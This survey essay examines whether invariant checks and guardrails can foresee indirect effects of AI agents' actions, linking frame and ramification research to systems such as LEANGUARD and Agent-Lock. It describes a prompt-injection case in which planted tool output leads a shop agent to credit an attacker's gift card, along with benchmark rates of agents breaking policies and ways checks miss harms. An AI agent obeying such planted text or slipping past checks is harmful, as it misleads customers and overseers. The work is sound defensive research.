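# Can invariant checks anticipate the indirect consequences of an agent's actions?

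## What an invariant check has to predict

An invariant check is a test that a computer system runs before an agent acts. The system predicts what the world would be like after the action and blocks the action if it would break the invariant, a condition that someone wants to hold at all times. The agents are mostly programs built on language models. They act by sending tool calls, which are structured requests to run an operation such as deleting a file or restarting a server. An invariant check can be part of a guardrail, which is software outside the agent that allows, blocks or changes these requests.

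The hard part of an invariant check is predicting what an action will do. Any checker can work out from a deletion request alone that the file will be gone. But the deletion may also break every program that reads the file, and the request doesn't mention those programs. Researchers in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that studies how to write down facts so that a program can draw conclusions from them, have worked on predicting such consequences since the end of the 1960s. They mostly had robots and planning programs in mind, but a guardrail has the same task of working out, from a description of the situation and an action, what will be true afterwards.

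### States, actions and effects

A fluent is a fact that can change over time, such as the light being on, the door being locked, or the backup being available. A state assigns a value to every fluent in a model. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) uses a simple formal version in which the list of fluents is fixed and finite, and each fluent is either true or false in a given state. With n fluents there are 2ⁿ possible assignments, so twenty fluents allow about a million.

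A "complete" state here is complete only relative to the list, and it leaves out nearly everything about the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence*, the fluents in a planning model are typically a fairly small set of features that somebody considers important, and modelers choose them much as statisticians choose variables. The entry's author knew of no systematic account in the AI literature of how to choose them well. This is a problem for a guardrail because a harm that affects only unlisted facts does not appear in the predicted state.

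An action takes the world from one state to another, and the effect model is the set of rules by which a checker predicts the change. Thielscher's basic rule has two parts. One is a set C of fluent values that must be present for the rule to apply. The other is a set E of new values for the same fluents. If the current state S contains C, the action leads to the state

(S \ C) ∪ E

which is S with C taken out and E put in. Every other value in S stays as it was.

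Effect models usually contain more than rules of this kind. *On Action Theory Change* (Varzinczak, 2014) divides their contents into three types of law and illustrates them with an agent that buys coffee from a machine. A static law is true in every possible state, for example that whoever holds a coffee holds a hot drink. An effect law gives the result of an action, for example that an agent without a coffee has one after buying. An executability law gives a circumstance in which the action is possible, such as the agent having a token to pay with.

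The coffee machine also shows the difference between direct and indirect effects. A direct effect is a change stated in the action's description, which here is that the agent gets coffee. An indirect effect, or ramification, follows from a direct effect through some dependency in the world. The law about buying does not mention hot drinks, but the agent ends up holding one because coffee is hot. Many indirect effects are this mundane, such as a person's shirt moving with them when they walk into a room. Indirect effects can also form long chains. In a deliberately silly example from Thielscher, someone flips a switch, and the only direct effect is that the switch changes position. But a light then goes out, a person in the dark runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the television implodes and sets off the fire alarm.

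### The frame, ramification and qualification problems

Making a correct prediction from an effect model requires solving three classical problems. In *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, Winslett (1988) asks which facts remain true after an action, which facts must change, and when it is reasonable to assume that the action will succeed.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the first of these, the frame problem, in 1969. The rules "painting a thing gives it a new color" and "moving a thing gives it a new position" do not logically imply that a freshly painted blue block is still blue after someone moves it. A modeler can add statements about what each action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. The usual remedy is inertia, the default assumption that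 a property keeps its value unless the model contains a reason for it to change. Logicians took about two decades to state this default without absurd results, and the entry describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

The ramification problem, as Ginsberg and Smith describe it in *Reasoning About Action II*, is that nobody can reasonably record all of an action's changes explicitly, so a program has to derive some of them. Most authors credit the problem to J. J. Finger's 1987 Stanford thesis. Thielscher points out that the thesis inspired the name, but its subject was how a planning program can use the logical consequences of a goal to narrow its search.

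McCarthy raised the qualification problem in 1977 in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*. People know that they can use a boat to cross a river, but McCarthy observes that this rule fails if a rowboat has a leak or no oars, and that a determined critic can keep inventing obstacles no one has thought of before. We would like to say that the boat will work "unless something prevents it", without listing in advance everything that might.

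Inertia solves one of these problems but makes another harder to notice. A checker needs it because most facts survive most actions, and a checker that treated all of them as uncertain would block everything. But the default is wrong wherever the world contains a dependency that the model lacks. In the encyclopedia entry's example, someone moves an object into a pot of paint. A model with no rule about paint pots predicts that the object will keep its old color, and it gives no warning because the prediction is consistent with its rules.

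### The loop

For every action that the agent proposes, an invariant check goes through four steps.

1. Read the current state.
2. Use the effect model to predict the successor states, meaning the states that may result from the action.
3. Test the invariant in each successor state.
4. Allow the action if the invariant holds in all of them, and otherwise block it.

If the action goes ahead, the world changes and the loop starts again with the agent's next request. In symbols, with S for the current state, a for the action, Succ(S, a) for the set of predicted successor states and I for the invariant:

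allow a in S if and only if I is true in every S′ in Succ(S, a).

Real guardrails differ a good deal in how much of this loop they carry out.

The plural in step 2 matters because a model often allows more than one outcome. Winslett imagines a living room with two ventilation ducts in the floor. Any object on a duct blocks it, and if both ducts are blocked the room becomes stuffy. A newspaper lies on the second duct, and a household robot moves the television onto the first. Under Winslett's description, either the newspaper stays put and the room becomes stuffy, or the newspaper flies off its duct and the air stays fresh. If the owner's invariant is that the room must not be stuffy, it fails in one of the two successor states, so the check blocks the move. A checker that computed only one of those states would block or allow the move depending on which one it happened to compute.

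In the logic that Varzinczak uses, a statement about every state an action can lead to is automatically true if there are no such states. For example, an agent without a token cannot buy coffee, so the model yields no successor state, and any invariant "holds in all of them". A program that followed the formula literally would then allow the purchase. This does no harm if the action really is impossible. But if the model is wrong about that, the program will have allowed an action without checking its results, so it is safer to block the action whenever the set of successor states is empty.

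All four steps operate on a description of the world. Winslett argues that an earlier method by Ginsberg and Smith went wrong because it did not distinguish the state of the world from the description of that state. The same distinction explains how an invariant check fails. Its result can follow correctly from the description and still be wrong about the world if the recorded facts or the effect rules are wrong or incomplete.

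### An example with a storage volume

In this invented example, a company lets an agent manage its storage and delete volumes, which are separate sections of disk space. The company's invariant is that at least one backup of the customer database is available. The only backup, B, is on volume V. The agent is clearing out old storage to save money and asks to delete V. Deleting V would destroy B.

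The checker's model has three relevant fluents: volume V exists, backup B is on V, and B is available. The direct effect of deleting V is that V no longer exists. The checker can predict the loss of B only if its model also contains a rule that deleting a volume makes every backup on it unavailable.

| Case | Is the rule in the model? | Recorded location of B | Prediction for "B is available" | Verdict |
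|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | yes | on V | false | block |
| (b) | no | on V | true, by inertia | allow |
| (c) | yes | none | true, by inertia | allow |

In case (a), the check works. The checker removes V from the state, finds that B was on V, applies the rule and marks B as unavailable. No other backup exists, so the invariant fails in the only successor state and V is not deleted.

Case (b) is the more disturbing failure because the checker has every relevant fact. The record shows that B is on V, which would be enough for a storage engineer to stop the deletion. But nothing in the model connects a backup's location to its availability. The deletion changes one fluent, inertia preserves "B is available", and so the deletion passes the check even though it destroys the company's last backup.

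In case (c), the rule connecting V to its backups is present, but the backup's location is missing, perhaps because someone made the backup by hand and never entered it. The rule applies only to backups on V, and the record lists none, so the check assumes by inertia that the backup stays unchanged.

The two failures look the same from outside, but they need different fixes. In case (b), someone who understands storage can write the missing rule once, and it will cover every volume the company owns. Case (c) needs an inventory, which goes out of date whenever someone moves a backup.

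Caution also helps in case (c), where the checker treated a missing entry as if it meant "not on V". It could instead treat the location as unknown and make a prediction for each possibility, as Winslett's method does with incomplete descriptions. B is gone in one of the resulting states, so the check blocks the deletion. But it will also block the deletion of every other volume that might hold B, until somebody finds out where B is. Caution doesn't help in case (b), because nothing shows the checker that a rule is missing. In Varzinczak's example, an agent buying coffee learns of a missing rule by accident. It had always assumed that one customer's purchase does not stop the next from using the machine, until the machine went out of order just after the customer ahead had bought a coffee. An agent that deletes volumes could learn of a missing rule in the same way, but it would lose the backup.

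How much of the world does someone have to model before an invariant check's approval is useful? Philosophers have asked a more general version of this question about robots. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and it is unclear how the robot could establish that it had revised every belief its action affected. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that there is no limit, fixed in advance, on what might turn out to be relevant. That worry has less force in a closed setting such as a chess game, where the designer knows all the relevant facts beforehand. A company's storage system lies between these cases. Its designers can list the volumes and the backups, but probably not everything that people and other programs rely on.

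A checker can also allow harm when its model is good. Suppose that a second backup of the customer database exists elsewhere, and that V also holds the only copy of the company's tax records. A checker with every rule and every location would correctly predict the loss of the tax records. It would still allow the deletion, because the invariant covers only the customer database.

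## How guardrails for language-model agents check an action

Most guardrails that researchers have recently built for language-model agents read the current state, compare the proposed tool call with a set of rules, and allow or block it. Unlike an invariant check, they do not predict the state after the action.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, November 2026) describes one such system in unusual detail and proves a theorem about its decisions. The system is written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

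### How LEANGUARD decides on a call

The paper's main example is an agent that handles exchanges for an online shop. An attacker has planted an instruction in the data that one of the agent's tools returns. If the agent follows it, it puts the price difference on the attacker's gift card without asking the customer.

LEANGUARD intercepts the agent's tool call before it reaches the shop's systems. An adapter, written for each business, takes a snapshot of the databases that hold the orders, customers and payments. It uses the snapshot to work out the facts that the rules need, such as who owns the order. Text inside a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a planted note claiming that the customer has agreed has no effect.

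The system then applies three kinds of rule. A permit authorizes a class of calls, and a call that satisfies no permit fails by default. A requirement adds a condition, for example that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. A forbid blocks a call. Even a broad permit can't override an unmet requirement or a forbid that applies.

Some rules depend on what happened earlier, and the present contents of a database may not show that. LEANGUARD keeps a journal of events and has three operators for asking about it:

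- PREVIOUS: the condition was true at the last relevant event.
- ONCE: a matching event happened at some earlier time.
- SINCE: the condition has stayed true ever since some earlier event.

Whoever writes a rule can limit each operator to a time window, or to events that concern the same customer, conversation or order. If the limit is to the same order, an agent that must first look at an order can't satisfy the rule by looking at a different one.

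Evidence can also be missing. Suppose a rule allows a cancellation if the flight has not departed, and the departure record is blank. A carelessly written program might take the blank to mean that the flight has not departed and allow the cancellation. LEANGUARD treats the blank as an error and denies any call for which a relevant part of the policy produces an error.

If the call passes, LEANGUARD records a reservation before the tool runs and afterwards records whether the call succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome. A single-use operation becomes unavailable as soon as the reservation exists. If the connection drops halfway through a refund, the agent can't simply send it again, because the first one may have gone through.

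In the shop example, LEANGUARD denies the call because the customer has not confirmed it and the gift card is not on the customer's account. The agent asks the customer and sends a corrected call, which passes.

### The admission formula and its guarantee

Let a be the proposed call, s the present state of the backend, o the evidence that the adapter derives from s and a, and H the history. Together they form the decision context c = (a, o, H). If p₁…pₖ are the permits that apply, r₁…rₘ the requirements and f₁…fₙ the forbids, the rule is

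allow a if and only if (p₁(c) ∨ … ∨ pₖ(c)) ∧ (r₁(c) ∧ … ∧ rₘ(c)) ∧ (¬f₁(c) ∧ … ∧ ¬fₙ(c)) ∧ ErrorFree(c).

At least one permit must be true, every requirement must be true, every forbid must be false, and the evaluation must produce no errors.

Sankar and colleagues proved that the program computing this decision agrees with a separate definition of the policy in temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. It follows that the agent cannot cause a transition that the policy denies, provided that the observations faithfully reflect the backend and every consequential tool call passes through the monitor. A bug in the adapter would break the first assumption, and the second would fail if the agent could reach the database another way.

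The guarantee also depends on the policy being right. A language model helped to draft the rules and people corrected them, but the proofs can't show that a rule is missing.

The formula does not include a successor state, because everything in LEANGUARD's context c exists before the call runs. The theorem is about which calls run, so it would still hold if an admitted call had a disastrous side effect.

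In the earlier example, volume V holds the only backup, B. A policy might let the agent delete a volume once its owner has confirmed. If the owner has forgotten about the backup and confirms, LEANGUARD allows the call and the backup is lost, even though the policy was followed exactly. To prevent this, someone has to add a requirement that the volume must not hold the last backup of anything important.

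Even with that requirement, denying calls when evidence is missing would help only if the inventory lists B with a blank location, which can produce an error. If nobody entered B, the list of backups on V is empty and the requirement is satisfied.

### What LEANGUARD stopped in tests

Sankar and colleagues first tested the system on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a retailer, an airline and a telecom company under written policies. They wrote 45 rules, covering 43 tools, for the parts of those policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. Five Qwen models then each attempted 278 tasks.

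The agents executed no calls that the rules forbid when LEANGUARD was on, but at least 33 without the guardrail, all of which changed data. Of these, 17 broke a rule about the order of events and 14 broke a rule about the current state, such as a condition on canceling a flight. The true number may be higher because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had consented.

That zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the violations were counted using the same rules that LEANGUARD enforces. As a more independent measure, a language model checked the episodes for breaches of the original written policies. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without the guardrail and 6.5% when LEANGUARD also gave the agent the failed rule and a hint. The task completion rate fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, which is not a statistically significant change.

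The researchers audited the 88 episodes that the judge still flagged. In some, the judge was wrong, such as when it objected to roaming activations for customers who really were abroad. Others involved requirements that no Lean rule covered, such as a limit on the total extra data a customer can buy. In a smaller group, the evidence of the customer's confirmation was wrong, for example because an approval was missing the payment limit the customer had set. Those cases violate the assumption of faithful observation, and no proof about the rules could have detected them.

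The second test used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. In this test, LEANGUARD has something closer to an effect model. Each of 199 tools has a reviewed contract that states a call's effects on resources, such as reading a record or placing a trade, and each effect needs explicit authorization. LEANGUARD blocks any call whose effects it cannot determine from the contract.

Excluding the medical tasks, where a separate problem distorted the results, 13% of the calls that LEANGUARD stopped in attack episodes used tools whose effects it could not model. Across the benchmark, almost half of all such calls were general shell commands, which can do nearly anything on a computer. Another 835 were stock trades at the market price, whose requests contained no price. The 13% includes only gaps that the system can detect. If a contract omits one of a call's effects, no error occurs and the call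 can pass.

The guardrail gave strong protection on DTap. Attackers who directly gave the agent harmful instructions succeeded in 57.9% of episodes without the guardrail and 5.9% with it. But the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks also fell sharply, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

Most of that drop came from testing the agents in a read-only deployment, where they had permission to read data but not to change it. Of the 1,918 legitimate tasks that agents completed only without the guardrail, 992 were medical tasks in which LEANGUARD refused to register the patient, and 810 first failed because the agent lacked write permission. Only 67 first failed because of an effect that the system could not model. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely need to change anything, success stayed at about 75%. The read-only restriction also inflates the protection figures, since many attacks need to change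 data too.

Some attacks need no tool call, such as when an agent misreports a bill or asks for a customer's passport details under a false pretext. In customer service and travel, attacks whose harm lay entirely in the response text succeeded in 30.2% of guarded episodes and 41.0% of unguarded ones. Across the whole benchmark, 289 attacks succeeded despite LEANGUARD, which did not allow a state-changing call in any of them.

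### Writing the prediction into the rule

LEANGUARD's rules about the backend are preconditions, which must be true before an action runs. A precondition can substitute for predicting an action's consequences if its author predicted them in advance.

Sankar and colleagues give the example of an account with 60 units of a 100-unit budget already spent when the agent proposes to spend another 70. A rule can require the amount already spent plus the new amount to be at most 100. This rule uses only the present state and the request, but its author has worked out how to calculate the total after the payment.

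More generally, the ideal precondition for an action a and an invariant I is true in exactly those states S where I holds in every member of Succ(S, a). A checker that tests this precondition doesn't need an effect model when it runs, because the rule's author already used one, perhaps only a mental one, to write the rule.

This is easy for a budget, where the effect is a sum. For indirect effects, the rule writer has to foresee each effect and find every action that could cause it. Deleting V destroys B, so deletion needs a rule. Reformatting V would also destroy B, and deleting the only decryption key would make B useless, so those actions need rules too. The list grows, for reasons covered in the section on laws and rules. If the checker had an effect model, the rule writer could instead state the invariant once, and the checker could work out which actions would violate it, provided that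 the model contained the right dependencies.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) shows how well the precondition approach can work when the person writing the rule has foreseen the danger. It presents a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. Before an action, a check can use the planned action and the state, which is what the agent has observed.

One test task asks a household robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. Before the robot pours, a rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot if it is not. Someone had already worked out what belongs on the list, so the rule can stop the robot without predicting a wet laptop or an electrical fault. This rule prevented 96 risky scenarios. With the full set of hand-written rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous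 tasks, while its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%.

The results were more mixed when Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. One rule was supposed to keep the robot from heating unsuitable things on a stove, but it did not flag heating a kettle of wine as unsafe. Whether the kettle is safe to heat depends on what someone put in it earlier, so a list of safe and unsafe objects is not enough. Another generated rule was too strict and banned all pouring, including watering the plants.

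AgentSpec can also trigger a rule after the state changes. In one driving example, when a vehicle appears within ten meters, the rule makes the car keep a greater distance. The rule doesn't require predicting how the vehicle got there. Such a rule helps when there is still time to correct the situation, but it would not restore a deleted backup.

Preconditions are also popular because most written rules for agents need nothing more. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, April 2026) examined the requirements in three benchmarks, τ²-bench, CAR-bench and MedAgentBench. The study found that symbolic guardrails, which apply explicit rules instead of a model's judgment, could enforce 74% of the requirements. Simple checks, mostly on the tool call itself, were enough for 95% of the enforceable ones. When the requirements appeared only in the agent's instructions,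 agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks.

These are good reasons to use simple checks, but the 74% is a share of written requirements and doesn't measure how many harms the checks would prevent. A requirement such as "do not cancel a flight that has already been flown" exists because somebody thought of the problem. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 agent safety and security benchmarks and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirements. The few that did were all for specialized agents with a limited set of tools, where it is easiest to list what might go wrong.

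### Which systems predict a state

Other recent guardrails differ in what they treat as the state, but nearly all of them test the present or the past.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes perhaps the simplest design. Before a tool call changes an airline database, a small read-only program looks up the relevant records and applies one policy rule. It might check whether a booking is eligible for cancellation or whether the agent has read a record before writing to it.

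Agent-C (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*) checks sequences of calls to enforce rules such as "identify the customer before opening an order". The state consists of the values that the tools store, and the tools' developers supply functions that read the relevant values just before a call. A solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical formulas, then checks whether the sequence can be completed without breaking a rule. For instance, if every opened file must later be closed, the agent may open a file because it can still close it afterwards.

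This looks ahead, but only at possible calls. Agent-C's rules cannot refer to a future call's output or to the state after that call. Kamath and colleagues' formal description of an agent includes a function that maps the current tool state and a call to the next tool state. But this function represents the tool actually running, and Agent-C has no copy of it to evaluate beforehand.

On two customer-service benchmarks, Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's policy compliance rate from 77.4% to 100%. The result depends on no other process changing the tools' state, which is a strong assumption for a storage system that several teams share.

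*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with links between events that may depend on each other. Users write their policy in Datalog, a simple language for logical rules. FORGE lets an action through only if the policy yields "allow" and does not yield "deny". The graph is useful for tracing where a piece of information came from. To cover what a deletion will break, the policy's author would also have to write rules for the deletion's effects.

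For each kind of action, *SecureGARD* (2026) has an effect rule that lists which facts the action requires, establishes and invalidates. This is close to Thielscher's rule from the previous section. Candidate rules come from verified runs of the agent. SecureGARD tests the requirements before the action but uses the effects afterwards, to update its record of the state. The same rules could produce a successor state in advance, and an invariant check could then test that state.

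Agent-Lock, which Addington presents in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, comes closest to a full invariant check. It is designed for security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's network for attacks. Their agents can isolate machines and revoke accounts, so a mistaken response can do as much damage as an attack. Agent-Lock's state consists of seven registries, which cover the organization's machines, identities, maintenance windows, approved changes, limits on disruptive actions, network dependencies and the reliability of evidence.

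Most of Agent-Lock's rules are preconditions. One blocks the agent from shutting down or isolating any of the most critical machines. Agent-Lock treats any machine missing from the inventory as critical.

Another rule blocks any sequence of actions that is predicted to cut off the systems the center needs for monitoring and for verifying identities. For example, an agent might try to isolate an ordinary-looking machine that happens to carry the monitoring traffic. The rule is meant to catch this indirect effect before it happens. No rule has to name the machine, because the danger can be inferred from the map of network dependencies.

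There is little evidence yet that Agent-Lock can anticipate an action's indirect consequences. Addington tested it on 50 synthetic incidents, where it reduced harmful or incorrect responses to zero, but the tests covered only the checks on individual plans, not the rule about connectivity. The safety argument also assumes that actions have no side effects beyond the changes in the model. For a system that predicts states, this leaves much of the ramification problem, the problem of working out an action's indirect effects, unaddressed.

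| System | What counts as state | What it tests before a call | Who supplies a tool's effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEANGUARD | backend snapshot and event journal | present state and history | reviewed contracts on DTap; nobody on τ²-bench |
| AgentSpec | what the agent has observed | present state and planned action | nobody; the rule's author must foresee them |
| Agent-C | values stored by the tools | present state and sequence of calls | nobody; the rule's author must foresee them |
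| FORGE | graph of recorded events | history and proposed action | the policy's author, if anyone |
| SecureGARD | record of verified facts | present state | rules from verified runs, used after the call |
| Agent-Lock | seven registries | present state and predicted connectivity | a model of changes, assumed complete |

Of these six systems, only Agent-Lock has a stated rule that checks the state an action is predicted to produce, and the published experiments do not test that rule.

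### Does checking before execution cover the effects?

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) objects that guardrails of this kind guarantee nothing about an action's effects once it runs in an external system. Its examples include AgentSpec and Pro2Guard, which estimates the chance that an agent will reach an unsafe state several steps later. The objection is correct for a system that tests only preconditions, and LEANGUARD's theorem has the same limit.

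One design requires the agent to submit an intent, a structured description of what it wants to do, together with a reason. A separate control system then checks the intent against the company's policies and the actual current state of its systems, and checks whether the reason fits the available information. If an agent wants to shut down a server because of "high CPU utilization" but the processor is running at 15%, the second check fails. If both checks pass, the control system issues temporary credentials limited to the approved action.

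The limited credentials stop the agent from acting on a different server, but losing one server can still break another. The evaluation function takes the intent, the present state and the policies as inputs, but not the next state, which appears in the paper's notation only as the result of an executed action. He and Yu prove that every executed action was approved, that the model could not learn the identities of the underlying systems, and that an auditor can reconstruct each action from the record. None of these guarantees covers an action's effects on the rest of the infrastructure. They also assume that the recorded context contains everything needed to judge whether an action is safe, and ensuring that it does is the hardest part of the problem.

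In their experiment, the system blocked all 2,500 intents in the unsafe group and executed 7,500 routine ones. The objection also applies to their own system, because the researchers sorted the intents into safe and unsafe at the start, so the test could not show whether an apparently routine action had a harmful effect that nobody expected.

The prototype behind the design makes some progress on indirect effects. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a test in which an agent submits a request to shut down a cloud server it has identified as unused, although other services depend on it. The prototype checks a live map of the infrastructure, finds the dependent services and rejects the request. In a second test, it stops an agent from reducing a cluster's capacity during peak traffic.

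The first of these checks is still a precondition, since it tests whether anything depends on the server now. But it is much better than a list of important servers, because a single rule against deleting anything with active dependents covers every harm that a deletion would cause through a recorded dependency, even if nobody has thought of that harm. The rule also blocks deletions that the dependent services would survive.

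It would probably not save the company's backup, though. Until the database fails, a backup may receive no traffic and have no dependent services, so on a map of active dependencies it looks like something an agent should clean up.

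## Deriving indirect effects from constraints

In a large program written in C, many pointers can refer to the same place in memory, so changing the value of one changes the value of all the others. Listing these changes for every instruction would be nearly impossible, but one sentence covers them all: pointers to the same place have the same value. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (Lin, 2003) uses this example to explain why a modeler would want a program to derive indirect effects.

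The sentence about pointers is a state constraint, a formula that the modeler takes to be true in every possible state. No action appears in it, so the modeler can write it once for all actions. For the same reason, a checker can't work out from the constraint alone what a particular action will do. The constraint only rules out some states, so the checker also needs a way to choose among the rest.

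### Changing as little as possible

An early answer was to choose the result that differs least from the present state. Ginsberg and Smith apply this idea to a set of formulas that describes the world. They add the action's stated consequences and remove just enough of the old formulas to make the set consistent again. They never remove protected formulas, which are mostly the constraints.

For example, a robot moves a television from a bookcase to a table. The description of the scene lists two relevant facts, that the television is on the bottom shelf and that nothing obscures the picture on the wall. The constraints are that an object can be in only one place and that anything on the table obscures the picture. Both facts conflict with the television's new position, so they have to be removed. The constraints then imply that the picture is obscured, even though the description of the move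 action doesn't mention the picture.

In symbols, let D be the description, P the protected formulas in it and C the consequences of the action. A possible world is a set T of formulas such that

C ∪ P ⊆ T ⊆ D ∪ C

where T is consistent and no larger set meets the same conditions. To find such sets, the program looks for every proof that the consequence is false and removes one premise from each. There are two proofs that the television is not on the table: it is on the shelf, and the picture is clear.

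Winslett objected that the predictions depend on how the description is written. In the living room from the first section, a newspaper lies on one of two ventilation ducts, and the robot moves the television onto the other. If the description includes the line "the room is not stuffy", Ginsberg and Smith's method gives two possible worlds, one in which the room becomes stuffy and one in which the newspaper flies off its duct. Without that line, the method gives only the first world, even though the other facts already imply the line. A check that the newspaper stays where it is would block the move under the first description and allow it under the second.

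The method can also reach false conclusions. The owner, Aunt Agatha, first asks the robot to put the television on either duct, and the description records that it is on duct 1 or duct 2. She then asks for it to be on duct 1, and later asks the robot to take it off. The method keeps the sentence "on duct 1 or duct 2" throughout, because nothing has required removing it. It therefore concludes that the television is on duct 2, when it could be anywhere except duct 1.

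Winslett's correction, the possible models approach, minimizes the change in the world instead of the change in its description. For each starting state that fits the description, it considers every state in which the action's consequences and the constraints are true. It discards any of these states if another differs from the starting state in only some of the same facts. The predicted results are the remaining states, collected over all the starting states.

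The comparison is between the sets of changes, not their sizes. In the living room, both outcomes move the television and block the free duct. The stuffy outcome also changes the air. The other outcome instead makes three further changes: the newspaper is no longer on its duct, it is now on the floor, and its duct is open. The stuffy outcome makes fewer changes, but neither set contains the other, so both outcomes remain possible.

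### A reason for every fact

Minimal change tells a checker which states to keep, but it doesn't explain why any particular fact changed. McCain and Turner, in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, give a definition that requires such an explanation. Let S be the present state, E the explicit effects of the action, B the constraints and S′ a candidate for the next state. Then S′ is a successor state if

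S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ∪ B ⊢ L}

Here L is a literal (a fluent or its negation), and ⊢ means "logically implies". The definition amounts to a four-step test.

1. Guess a candidate S′.
2. Keep the facts that S and S′ have in common, which inertia explains.
3. Add the explicit effects and the constraints.
4. Derive every literal that follows, and accept S′ if the result is exactly S′.

S′ is a fixpoint because applying the calculation to it returns the same state. Every fact in a successor state either carries over from the previous state or follows from the action, together with the constraints and the unchanged facts.

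In McCain and Turner's first example, a person is alive and walking when an action makes Alive false. The constraint is that anyone who is walking is alive. One candidate for the next state is {¬Alive, ¬Walking}, where ¬ means "not". It has nothing in common with the present state, but it passes because ¬Alive is the explicit effect and ¬Walking follows from it by the constraint. The other candidate, {¬Alive, Walking}, fails because Walking would carry over by inertia and, by the constraint, imply Alive, which contradicts the explicit effect. So the model predicts that the person stops walking, although the action's description doesn't mention walking.

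This definition looks very different from Winslett's, but McCain and Turner proved that the two always give the same successor states, so they share a fault, which appears in a simple electric circuit.

### Two switches and a light

Suppose a light is on exactly when two switches are in the same position. The first switch is down, the second is up, and the light is off. Someone flips the first switch up. We would expect the light to come on, but minimal change also allows an outcome in which the light stays off and the second switch flips down by itself. Both outcomes satisfy the constraint again by changing one further fact, so minimal change doesn't favor either one.

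But a constraint can be used to draw inferences in any direction. If the first switch is up and the light is off, the second switch must be down. As Thielscher points out for a similar circuit, this is good reasoning for working out the second switch's position from observation. It is a bad guide to what flipping a switch will cause.

McCain and Turner therefore replace constraints with causal rules, which work in one direction only. A rule φ ⇒ ψ lets a checker derive ψ once it has derived φ, but it doesn't allow the checker to derive "not φ" from "not ψ". The circuit needs two rules:

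(Up1 ≡ Up2) ⇒ On

¬(Up1 ≡ Up2) ⇒ ¬On

where Up1 and Up2 mean that the switches are up and ≡ means "has the same truth value as". The definition of a successor state becomes

S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢_C L}

where ⊢_C means "follows by logic together with the causal rules in C". There are four candidates in which the first switch is up.

| Candidate | Shared with the present state | With the constraint | With causal rules |
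|---|---|---|---|
| Up1, Up2, On | Up2 | pass: On follows | pass: On follows |
| Up1, ¬Up2, ¬On | ¬On | pass: ¬Up2 follows | fail: nothing implies ¬Up2 |
| Up1, Up2, ¬On | Up2, ¬On | fail: contradiction | fail: contradiction |
| Up1, ¬Up2, On | nothing | fail: nothing implies ¬Up2 or On | fail: nothing implies ¬Up2 or On |

The rules allow only the state in which the light comes on. No rule has a switch position as its result, so only an action can change a switch.

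The same fault can make a guardrail useless. *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* (McIlraith, 1997) describes a power plant in which a pump supplies water to a boiler. One constraint is that water flows if the pump is on and both the pump and the power supply are working normally. Under minimal change, turning the pump on has three possible results: water flows, the power supply develops a fault, or the pump does. A guardrail with the invariant "the pump must be in working order" would therefore never let anyone turn the pump on. McIlraith's remedy is again to read the constraint in one direction, so that it can change only whether water flows.

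Someone has to supply these directions, because the constraint doesn't contain them. In Thielscher's method, the modeler lists which facts can influence which others, for example that each switch can influence the light. A program then generates the causal rules from this list and the constraints. The list is usually easy to write for switches and lights, but harder when the modeler doesn't know how a system works inside.

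How does the choice between constraints and causal rules affect an invariant check? McCain and Turner proved that turning every causal rule back into an ordinary "if … then" constraint can add successor states but never removes any. So if an invariant holds in every state that the constraints allow, it also holds in every state that the causal rules allow. Causal rules thus avoid some false alarms, such as the one about the pump. (Sometimes they leave no successor state at all, which can mean that a constraint blocks the action instead of changing its result. The next section deals with that case.)

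But causal rules can also remove an outcome that could happen. Suppose the modeler of the living room writes a rule that two blocked ducts cause stuffy air, but no rule about air moving newspapers. The newspaper then stays where it is in every predicted state, so a check that it doesn't move passes. Yet Ginsberg and Smith, and also Winslett, thought that a powerful ventilation system might well blow an object off a duct. A modeler who isn't sure can write each constraint as a rule whose condition is always true. McCain and Turner show that this brings back exactly the predictions of minimal change, including the one in which the newspaper is blown off the duct.

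### Why the invariant must hold in every successor state

The move in the living room example has two possible outcomes. One possible check would approve the move if the invariant holds in at least one of them. That would be reckless even with a single invariant, and the result is stranger with two invariants.

Suppose that Aunt Agatha wants the room to stay fresh and the newspaper to stay on its duct. The room stays fresh if the newspaper flies off, and the newspaper stays put if the room becomes stuffy. A checker that tests each wish separately and requires only one good outcome for each will approve the move, even though no outcome satisfies both wishes. This can't happen if the checker requires each invariant to hold in every successor state. Two invariants each hold in all the states exactly when their combination does, so the checker can test them together or separately with the same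 result.

Testing only one state, such as the most likely one, doesn't solve the problem either. Testing the stuffy state would reveal only the danger to the air, and testing the other state would reveal only the danger to the newspaper.

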